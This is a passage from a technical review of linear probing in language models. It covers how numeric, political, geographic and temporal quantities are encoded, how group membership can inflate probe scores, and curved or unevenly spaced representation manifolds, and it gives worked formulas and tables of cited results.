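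For Mistral-7B, R² was above 0.998 on new numbers with two to nine digits, and the median error was 2.3%. On numbers from scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. The median error looks better than R² because the worst errors affect only R². Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different directions.

The probes also transferred poorly between ways of writing a number. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A single direction can fit both notations almost perfectly, but the probe must be trained on both to find it.

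Even the accurate probes were poor at comparing similar numbers. Comparing a probe's predictions for two numbers became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. The high R² is misleading because the numbers cover a wide range. For numbers spread evenly over lengths of two to nine digits, an R² of 0.998 allows a typical error of about 27%.

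A yes/no probe on the last token of the question did better, identifying the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The models' own answers were right in only 50% to 70% of cases. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about numbers that they can't reliably express in their answers.

However, the probe learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the models saw a single example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which was the correct choice in that example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first. Some of the errors therefore came from copying the position of the example's answer instead of comparing the numbers.

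Fine-tuning the models on the same training questions allows a fairer test against the probes. It raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the probes, which cut the gap from 39 percentage points to about 5. Adding the probe's loss to the fine-tuning objective raised the average to 94.8%, though it slightly lowered accuracy for one of the seven models. This suggests that making the comparison easier to read from the activations can help a model answer, but the researchers did not edit the activations directly to test whether the model uses that information.

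*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics. Linear models trained on activations gave better estimates of figures such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets than the language models' written answers did. A few dozen labelled examples were enough to train the linear models. Here too, training on labels may explain part of the gap.

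Probes can also predict a number before the model writes it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a probe predicted the order of magnitude of a model's next forecast in a time series with over 90% accuracy.

Studies disagree on whether the models encode values on a logarithmic or linear scale, and good results with logarithmic targets do not settle the question. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that a smooth logarithmic curve may be straight enough over short ranges for linear probes to work.

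### Properties of chemical elements

Lei and Cooper trained linear support vector probes on the first 50 elements of the periodic table to predict five closely related attributes: atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity, group (the column of the table) and period (the row). R² was high in the middle layers and again in the last layer. Models have probably seen these values many times in training, and recognising the elements may have raised the scores.

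The probes could also recover properties that the prompt did not mention. In the early and middle layers, a probe predicted an element's group about as well from prompts about atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In later layers, the prompts about atomic number gave much worse results. Lei and Cooper take this to mean that the middle layers retrieve related facts together and that later layers keep mainly the information needed to predict the next word.

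Their comparison of read-out directions supports the same conclusion. Directions for different properties became more similar in the middle layers and less similar in later ones. But similarity alone is weak evidence of a shared representation. Atomic number and atomic mass increase almost together, so two probes would have similar weights even if the model stored only one of them. The later drop in similarity is more informative, because the relationship between the properties does not change from layer to layer.

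Lei and Cooper also tested the scale by intervention. For each element, they fitted a straight line relating the other elements' activations to atomic number, and used it to predict the missing element's activation. They inserted this prediction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B, in a prompt that asked for the atomic number of an unnamed "element". The model's answers were in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.96 with the intended atomic numbers, but only 38% were within two of the right value, compared with 10% when the atomic numbers were shuffled. With some curved arrangements in place of the straight line, more than 70% of the answers were within two.

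## Telling a graded scale from group membership

Latitudes, years of death and political positions all vary far more between groups than within them. Two towns in Portugal have similar latitudes compared with towns worldwide, and members of the same party in a polarised parliament vote similarly. A probe that detects only the country, the century or the party can therefore score well on the usual measures, as Probe A did with the invented star ratings. Its score depends on the number and sizes of the groups, and there is an exact formula for rank correlations.

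### The rank correlation that sorting alone produces

Suppose a researcher ranks equal numbers of Democratic and Republican lawmakers from most liberal to most conservative, and every Republican is ranked more conservative than every Democrat. She divides the ranks by the number of lawmakers, so they run evenly from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 1/12. The average rank is 1/4 for Democrats and 3/4 for Republicans. Each is 1/4 away from the overall average of 1/2, so the variance between parties is (1/4)² = 1/16. Party membership therefore accounts for (1/16)/(1/12) = 75% of the variance in ranks, and differences within parties account for the other 25%.

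Now take a probe that puts every lawmaker on the correct side but orders the members of each party at random. Its ranks agree with the true ranks on the 75% of the variance between parties and are unrelated to them on the rest, so its Spearman correlation is 0.75. If the probe can also order lawmakers within parties, the correlation is

Spearman = 0.75 + 0.25r

where r is the rank correlation within a party, averaged over the two. Even a probe that ordered both parties exactly backwards (r = −1) would score 0.50.

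A predictor that gives all Democrats one score and all Republicans another does better than one that separates the parties but orders the members of each at random. Its correlation is higher, at √0.75 or about 0.87, because it adds no random variation within parties. A probe that gives every lawmaker a different score needs a within-party correlation above 0.46 to beat it.

If the parties have shares p and 1 − p, the 0.75 becomes 3p(1 − p), which is 0.74 for a 55–45 split and 0.27 for a 90–10 split. If there are more than two groups, with shares p_k, and the probe puts the groups in the right order, it becomes 1 − Σp_k³, which is 0.89 for three equal groups and 0.96 for five.

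### Political positions of US lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative 552 American politicians are. These were the president and everyone who served in Congress between 2019 and 2021. The target was the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Political scientists compute the score from voting records, placing lawmakers who vote together close to each other.

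The researchers asked three language models for a statement by each politician and supplied the start of the answer, such as "In 2019, Susan Collins said that". They recorded the activations at that point, so the probes used what the model associates with the name rather than a finished statement. They fitted a separate ridge probe to each attention head, training on half of the politicians and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves.

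The table gives Spearman correlations for the best of each model's 1,024 heads and for the averaged predictions of the 32 best heads. The values of r are calculated from the formula above, assuming two equal and fully separated parties. Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within parties in the main text or the appendices.

| Model | Best head | Implied r | 32 best heads | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
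| Llama-2-7B | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.846 | 0.38 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.861 | 0.44 | 0.885 | 0.54 |

The probes probably do more than detect the party, even though party labels alone would score 0.87, more than the best head of any of these models. A score of 0.854 requires an r of at least 0.42, which is far above chance for groups of this size. If the probe puts some politicians on the wrong side, it must order the rest better to reach the same score. For example, if a random 5% of each party landed at random positions on the other side, r among the remaining 95% would have to be about 0.75.

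Two problems weaken the evidence for a graded scale. Kim and colleagues picked the best heads using the same cross-validation that produced the scores, so the scores are somewhat too high. Even with shuffled targets, the best head scored about 0.15. A moderate correlation within parties could also come from recognising smaller groups, such as caucuses or home states.

The target scores can also be a poor guide to differences within a party. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of political polarity in notes on the social network X, cites earlier work showing that when parties are strongly polarised, votes line up along the party split. A single left–right scale then fits the votes well even if lawmakers differ on several separate issues. Two Democrats with neighbouring scores may therefore disagree about quite different things, and a probe may fail to order them because there is hardly any left–right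 difference between them to detect.

### Checks that a party detector would also pass

Kim and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones, with best correlations of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. This supports a linear read-out, but it doesn't distinguish a graded scale from party membership, because a party label is also easy to read linearly.

They also changed the targets to test whether the heads could predict just any systematic label. Cubing the DW-NOMINATE scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing, left the rank correlation near 0.84–0.86 but lowered R² from 0.82–0.83 to 0.60–0.63. Taking the sine of ten times the score, which scrambles the order, lowered the rank correlation to about 0.55 and R² to 0.26–0.30.

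Party membership alone could produce a similar drop in R² for the cubed scores, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the activations contain the original spacing. Suppose the party averages are −0.45 and 0.45 and scores within each party follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. Predicting each party's average then gives an R² of 0.90 for the original scores but only 0.55 for their cubes, because cubing exaggerates the differences among the most extreme members. The same predictor reaches an R² of 0.20 for the sine, since typical Democrats and Republicans have sines of opposite sign.

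In a more demanding check, the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. Each prompt named an outlet, and the researchers compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels rate articles from left to right. The rank correlations were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720. A probe that split the outlets cleanly into a left half and a right half would score 0.75, so these results don't show that the probes order outlets within each half. Still, outlets have no official party, and splitting them at the middle would require some information about degree. The result is good evidence that the direction captures more than the names of politicians.

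Finally, Kim and colleagues steered the models along the probes' weights while the models wrote about nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of 1,134 short essays, and its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters on a sample of 21 essays. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.607 for Llama-2-7B, 0.396 for Mistral-7B and 0.381 for Vicuna-7B. In Llama-2-7B, steering the first 21 layers changed the slant, but steering the last 11 had almost no effect.

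Steering of this kind doesn't require a graded scale, because a direction fitted to party labels can have much the same effect. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a yes/no probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using only the author's party as the label. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.935. Part of that separation may come from recognizing individual members, unless each member's tweets were all in the same fold. Pushing the model along this direction changed its completion of "Medicare for All would" from praise for universal coverage to a warning of "a nightmare for taxpayers". But the model produced text opposing the repeal of Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it.

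Tam also reports that classifying by the difference between the two parties' average activations reached an AUROC of only 0.715, and suggests that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. This low score is weak evidence for that, because a probe that cancels noise can outperform a difference of averages even when party membership moves the activations along a single direction. Tam leaves the distinction between party and ideology to later work.

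### Other tasks, images and the European Parliament

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether the DW-NOMINATE direction affects tasks other than writing. One task was to judge whether 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2-7B to the left made it call most of them conservative, and steering it to the right made it call most of them liberal, as if the centre had moved. Qwen-2.5-7B behaved similarly at most settings, but Llama-3.1-8B mostly did the reverse. Steering also changed the slant of texts that Llama-2-7B was supposed to rewrite neutrally.

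Steering along this direction had little consistent effect on simulated votes. Models answering as a liberal chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at every steering strength, and when Llama-2-7B answered as a conservative, steering it to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. The direction therefore influences some political judgements but does not set a single political position across all tasks.

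Zhang (2026) extended this work to images in the thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applying the probe trained on names to official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with DW-NOMINATE, compared with 0.58 for images that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member. Zhang acknowledges that the model may have recognised some of the faces. A noisy party detector could also explain correlations of this size. If party accounts for 90% of the variance in the target, a score that correlates with party at 0.57 and contains no other information about the target will correlate with the target at 0.54.

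The European Parliament is a useful comparison because it has no two-party split. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used left–right scores computed from the votes of 695 members between 1999 and 2004. Nourji repeated the experiment with the US Congress and added a control that prompted the model only to spell each American politician's name backwards. The table gives the Spearman correlation for the best head.

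| Target and prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, three terms from 1999 to 2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| US Congress, name backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The results for earlier Congresses rule out the age of the data as the main reason for the low European scores. Nourji suggests that English training text contains less about European members, and that the European left–right scale may differ from the American one. The American scores may also depend heavily on the split between the two parties. European members do not form two well-separated blocs, so a probe has to place members from several political groups and 15 countries, and making a single distinction raises its score less.

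The control also fits this explanation. Sorting by party, with random order within each party, would give a score of about 0.75, close to the 0.771 for Llama-2-7B and above the other two scores. The political prompt may reveal some order within the parties, or it may only separate the parties more cleanly.

Nourji found that the heads that predicted best for Congress also tended to predict best for the European Parliament. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either ranking and the control's. But the two political prompts have nearly the same wording, unlike the control prompt. The same heads could rank highly because they carry information about a named person at that point in the prompt. Predicting a politician's age or home region with the political prompt would test this. Nourji notes that separating ideology from identity would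 require analyses that control for party and country, which nobody has yet reported for these probes.

### Places and dates from fixed word vectors

Barenholtz ran such an analysis for geography and history, on Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets of places worldwide and historical figures. The paper compares two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, with static embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words. No network processes the name, so anything a probe recovers from these averages comes from fixed word associations.

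Ridge probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the collection of vectors. Some of the associations are easy to recognise. The vectors for names of places farther east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for names of places farther west are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue.

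Llama-2-7B did much better, with an R² of 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Compressing its vectors to 300 numbers, the size of the word vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02, so their larger size doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gain comes from the model's later layers, since averaging its input vectors for the tokens of a name gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60.

Some of the difference comes from knowing which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. On the items they covered, these vectors scored 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death on the same items. It was also clearly more precise, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km. Barenholtz points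 out that the comparison isn't even, because the article vectors come with each item already identified and the datasets also come from Wikipedia.

A strong static baseline shows that the information doesn't require a language model, but not whether the information is graded, since word associations could in principle support a smooth scale. To test whether it is graded, Barenholtz measured how much a group label could explain. A predictor that gave every place the average coordinates of its country reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. One that gave every person the average death year of their century reached 0.996. Both scored higher than Llama-2-7B, even though neither orders the items within a group.

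### How high should a within-group correlation be?

Barenholtz then subtracted the group averages from both predictions and targets and correlated what remained. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude within countries, 0.23 for longitude within countries and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. Barenholtz concludes that every representation orders items poorly within groups and that the language models' advantage is mostly in coarse sorting.

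Low values of this kind can also come from a genuine scale with noise, because the same errors lower a correlation more when the targets span a narrower range, as in the Italian learner essays. Suppose a probe's score equals the true value plus an error of the same typical size everywhere, and let w be the share of the target's variance that lies within groups. The expected correlation within groups is then

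√(R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²))

The value of w is about 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. The last column of the table gives the result of applying this formula to Barenholtz's results. GloVe is one of the collections of word vectors.

| Target and groups | Vectors | R² | Correlation within groups | Expected from an evenly noisy scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, countries | GloVe | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
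| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Longitude, countries | GloVe | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Year of death, centuries | GloVe | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For places, every correlation is well below what an evenly noisy map would give, so the probes rely partly on recognising countries. For years of death, the correlations are almost exactly what a noisy timeline would give. Each century covers only 100 years of the target variable, and the median error of Llama-2-7B is 95 years, so no probe with that accuracy could order people well within a century. The low correlation within centuries is therefore not evidence that the model merely sorts people into periods.

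The same problem affects another of Barenholtz's tests. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the person's true century raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94, even though it discarded all order within centuries. Because averaging cancels random errors, the same replacement would also raise the R² of a noisy timeline from 0.78 to about 0.95.

### Removing groups and holding them out

A probe can order items poorly within groups even when the activations contain that order. Its weights minimise total error, and for latitude 96% of the variance lies between countries. Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the country label, and trained a new probe on what remained.

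The new probe could no longer tell countries apart, and its overall R² fell to about zero. Within countries, however, its predictions for Llama-2-7B correlated more strongly with latitude (0.55, up from 0.35) and longitude (0.53, up from 0.23). The activations contain a fair amount of linear information about where in a country a place lies, but the ordinary read-out direction captures it poorly. Some of the within-country correlation may still come from sorting places into smaller groups, such as American states. Removing static word associations as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so only part of the information overlaps with those associations.

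Barenholtz also tested the probes on whole groups absent from training, holding out each continent in turn. R² was negative for every representation, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. For Llama-2-7B, it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were held out, the typical error in longitude was 152 degrees. This is a severe test, since a probe trained without data from the western end of the map must extrapolate far beyond its training range.

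The results for time allow a fairer judgement because some of the held-out periods lie between others. The table gives median errors in years.

| Year of death held out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |
| Nothing held out (random split) | 174 | 101 |

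Probes on Llama-2-7B are nearly as accurate on the three middle periods as on a random split. The period from 1600 to 1814 is the most informative because it lies well away from the average date. A probe that had only learned a typical value for each century in its training data would have no value for people from this period, yet the median error is 97 years. This agrees with the small loss that Gurnee and Tegmark saw when they left out single centuries. The probes fail at the two ends, where they have to extrapolate, which lowers the overall R² to 0.19.

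Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, and results for bigger ones may be better within groups or when continents are held out. The analysis also includes no interventions, so it can't show which information the models use.

### Avoiding a word does not avoid its vocabulary

The remaining two cases in Barenholtz's paper concern pain and emotion, where researchers had tried to rule out explanations based on wording. In the pain case, directions in 25 language models separated sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, neutral events and other things, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and counts of keywords and similar surface features reached 0.73. The language models had a clearer advantage over static vectors when separating pain from intense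 positive experiences, where the static vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71.

The other case used short stories about twelve emotions, written under instructions not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. Static vectors still separated each emotion from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief, for example, can avoid the word "grief" and still mention funerals. The original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used a replication with stories written by another model.

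Both experiments used categories, but the problem is just as serious for intensity. Furious reviews use different words from mildly disappointed ones, so a probe can order them by recognising the kinds of words they contain. It could still do this if writers were asked to avoid "terrible" and "awful".

### A procedure for testing a scale

A researcher whose probe has a high correlation can combine these tests. The example here uses lawmakers, but the steps also apply to reviews grouped by film or essays grouped by corpus.

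1. Choose groups that the target doesn't define. Parties and countries are suitable. Centuries are not suitable for years of death, and star levels are not suitable for star ratings.
2. Find out what sorting alone would score. For R², predict each test item from its group's average in the training data. For rank correlation, shuffle the probe's own test scores among the members of each party, recompute Spearman, and repeat this 1,000 times. Unlike the 0.75 in the formula, this baseline doesn't assume equal parties or perfect separation.
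3. Measure the correlation within groups, and compare it with zero, with the value expected from an evenly noisy scale, and with the noise ceiling within groups. For confidence intervals, Barenholtz resamples whole countries.
4. Subtract each group's average from the training targets and fit a new probe. If this probe orders lawmakers within parties much better than the original did, the activations contain the finer order and the original direction missed it.
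5. Fit a direction using Democrats only and test whether it orders Republicans. A shared liberal–conservative scale should transfer. Separate features for each party's factions probably would not.
6. Hold out whole groups, and report the order within each one separately from the average error. As with the learner essays, a direction may transfer even if its zero point does not. Groups in the middle of the range test interpolation, and groups at the ends test extrapolation.
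7. Repeat every step with static word vectors for the same items.

All of these steps use existing texts or names, in which degree varies along with other properties. A more direct test uses sentences that differ only in degree. For film reviews, a researcher could write "The film was slightly disappointing" and replace "slightly" with "fairly", "very" and "extremely". Every version is negative, so a probe can't pass the test just by separating negative reviews from positive ones.

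A probe might still respond to the adverb alone. To check for this, the researcher should add a second series with "enjoyable" in place of "disappointing". A probe for how positive a review is should give falling scores in the first series and rising scores in the second. No linear probe on averaged word vectors can do this, because replacing "slightly" with "extremely" changes the average by the same amount in both series and so moves the score in the same direction. Barenholtz notes that averaged vectors can't handle scenarios where one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly constant, and expects such scenarios, along with steering, to give the best evidence about the models themselves.

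The same design works for political position. A prompt could describe a fictional senator who votes with her party 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% of the time. Greater loyalty should lower the DW-NOMINATE prediction for a Democrat and raise it for a Republican, while a probe that only follows the size of the number would move the same way for both. An invented name also prevents the model from recalling a real politician's reputation. If the predictions don't change, the researcher still has to check whether the probe fails on descriptions in general, because Kim and colleagues trained theirs on names. Adding a few described senators from both parties and every level of loyalty to the training data would show whether it does.

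## Curved and unevenly spaced scales

Testing a probe on sentences that differ only in degree can show whether its scores rise with the degree, but not what path the activations take. A linear probe could do well whether the activations move along a straight line, bend round an arc or bunch together at one end.

### How well a straight line reads an arc

Suppose a network encodes a quantity from 0 to 100 as a position on a half circle, without noise, and equal steps in the quantity are equal steps along the arc. Let u be the angle from the middle of the arc, running from −π/2 to π/2, so that the activation is (sin u, cos u). The second coordinate has the same value at u and −u. It therefore correlates with neither u nor sin u, and the best linear probe ignores it. If the values are evenly spread, then

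Var(u) = π²/12, Var(sin u) = 1/2, Cov(u, sin u) = 2/π

R² is the squared correlation between u and sin u:

R² = (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ = 0.9855

The Spearman correlation is exactly 1, because sin u rises all the way along the half circle.

On a full circle, u runs from −π to π. The variance of u grows to π²/3, the variance of sin u is still 1/2, and the covariance is 1, so

R² = 1 / (π²/3 × 1/2) = 6/π² = 0.61

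Now sin u rises over the middle half of the range and falls over the outer quarters, which lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.75. The last column of the table is for the reverse regression, and gives the share of the variance in the activations that a straight-line function of the quantity explains.

| Arc | R² of the best linear probe | Spearman | Activation variance explained by the quantity |
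|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Half circle | 0.986 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Three-quarter circle | 0.904 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Full circle | 0.608 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The half-circle probe distorts the spacing despite its high R². It scores the values 0 and 10 at 9.5 and 11.5, which are 2 points apart, but scores 45 and 55 at 43.7 and 56.3, which are 12.6 points apart. A plot of the errors against the true values would show the bend, since the errors change sign three times along the scale.

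A curve that bends through more dimensions can be easier for a linear probe to read. If the full circle also had coordinates for the sines and cosines of 2u and 3u, R² would rise from 0.61 to 0.61 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9) = 0.83. At the extreme, every value has its own dimension, and a linear probe can read the quantity perfectly even though the activations contain no order, as with the earlier latitude probe built from country features.

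### Counting characters

A curve in a real network closely resembles the half circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters are already in the current line. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and trained a linear probe to predict this count from activations after the second layer ("layer 1", counting from zero), with an R² of 0.985.

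They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance required six principal components. Ten features from a sparse dictionary, learned with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one was active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

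To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues edited its activations on a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

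Bending this scale helps the model compare the count c with the line width k. Attention compares vectors by dot products. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to c × k, which grows with both numbers and doesn't peak where they match. On a circle, the dot product of the points at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which peaks when the angles are equal. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to where the count is just below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform such a rotation. Before a head's transformation, the directions for counts and widths had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarities were close to 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly smaller. The bend also lets the model keep 150 values distinguishable without very long vectors.

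Some counts need less curvature than others. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, both between 1 and 15, were represented along only moderately curved paths in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This arrangement let a flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" predict line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of count and line width. They learned what to look for by examining the sparse features.

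### Learning the shape from the data

Averaging the activations at each value works for 150 counts with plenty of text, but not for places or dates with few examples each. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) proposes the Manifold Probe, which finds the curve by regression. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the release year z, while the Manifold Probe also learns which functions of z can be predicted linearly from the activations.

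The method assumes that an activation h is the sum of a point on the curve, which depends only on z, and a part that is independent of z. It then works as follows:

1. Find a function f₁, a weight vector w and a constant b that make f₁(z) and w · h + b as close as possible. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise f₁ = 0 would fit perfectly. One penalty discourages large weights and another discourages wiggly functions.
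2. Find a second function f₂ in the same way, uncorrelated with the first, and continue for as many dimensions as needed.
3. For each function, compute the encoding direction a_k, the average of f_k(z) times the centred activation.
4. Put the pieces together. The curve is a₁f₁(z) + a₂f₂(z) + ..., and each z gives one point on it.

The first step can alternate between two easy problems. It fits the weights by ridge regression while holding the function fixed, then fits the function as a smooth curve through the probe's scores while holding the weights fixed. The third step uses the same covariance as Haufe and colleagues' formula, so the method distinguishes the direction used to read a feature from the direction that encodes it.

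On the full circle, the Manifold Probe would return the sine and cosine of u, each with an R² of 1, whereas an ordinary probe for u gets an R² of 0.61.

Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B with two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets: 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each dataset served as test data. For release dates, the most predictable function at every layer was almost exactly the year, and its R² was about the same as that of ordinary ridge regression. Other functions were also predictable, so the dates lie on a curve whose main trend is straight. For places, the most predictable function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, the two axes that researchers usually probe for.

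A rotation that makes the functions as sparse as possible turned the top five functions of time into bumps centred on different decades, and many of the top 32 functions of place into patches over single states. Modell concludes that the activations approximately separate decades and states. The separation of decades is rough, since the decade functions had a test R² of only 0.34 to 0.44. Maximising sparsity also favours localised functions, so the rotation would probably produce bumps on any smooth curve with five dimensions. Finding decade detectors therefore does not rule out a smooth timeline, or the reverse, because both can describe the same curve.

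The assumption of independence is doubtful for this data because songs from the 1950s differ from recent ones in genre and title style. Anything that changes with the date becomes part of the fitted curve. The method also needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models.

### Steering along the curve

Modell tested whether Llama 2 uses the time curve. He multiplied the curve's point for a target year by 100 and added the result to the activation at the end of a work's title. The test covered 1,400 works, every layer and target years from 1950 to 2020. In the most responsive layers, around 8 and 14, this raised the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the edits barely changed how often the model answered with a year.

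The fitted curve lies in three dimensions, so each target year can have its own direction, whereas multiples of a single direction can only push answers earlier or later. But Modell did not compare the method with moving each activation a suitable distance along the ordinary direction for years, so it is unclear how much the curve adds. A factor of 100 also moves the activation far from the curve.

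Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths between activations for other concepts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B small problems such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" and averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer. They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along a smooth curve through the averages or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the values in between. Along the straight line, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

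They also report that distances along the activation curve match distances between the model's output distributions much better than straight-line distances do. When the concept was age, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances. The 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, and weaker than the steering experiment. The activation curve and the curve of output distributions pass through the ages in the same order, and distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbouring ages. If the steps on each curve are roughly even, both distances grow with the difference in age, so they must correlate almost perfectly whatever the shapes of the curves.

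*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem in a model predicting numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out when the mean reached 500, while steering along the curve kept their shape.

### Uneven spacing and the step from 9 to 10

A path can also have uneven steps. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* measured the distances between the average activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Moving from 10 to 100 therefore changes the activation about as much as moving from 100 to 1,000. A probe could not have shown this spacing. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions,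 a ridge probe reached an R² of 1 at every layer, and it would have done so for almost any spacing. Even with more data, an accurate log-magnitude probe like that of Yuchi and colleagues does not establish the spacing, because the activations may follow a curved path.

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) also looked for a sudden jump on this scale where numbers gain a digit. Such a jump would resemble what psychologists call categorical perception. People tell two stimuli apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them, as with two speech sounds on either side of the line between "b" and "p".

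Cacioli used 17 numbers from 4 to 20 for the boundary at 10, and 13 numbers from 70 to 130 for the boundary at 100. The controls were the numbers from 11 to 19, with a pretend boundary at 15, and numbers from 130 to 170, with one at 150. The analysis compared two predictions of the distance between the activations for x and y:

- **Smooth:** |log x − log y|
- **With a jump:** |log x − log y|, plus 1 if the boundary lies between x and y

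The table shows how much the jump raised the rank correlation with the actual distances, averaged over each model's middle layers. The last column gives the extra variance in distances that crossing 10 explained in a separate regression.

| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 (control) | Extra variance at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | 7% |
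| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | 17% |
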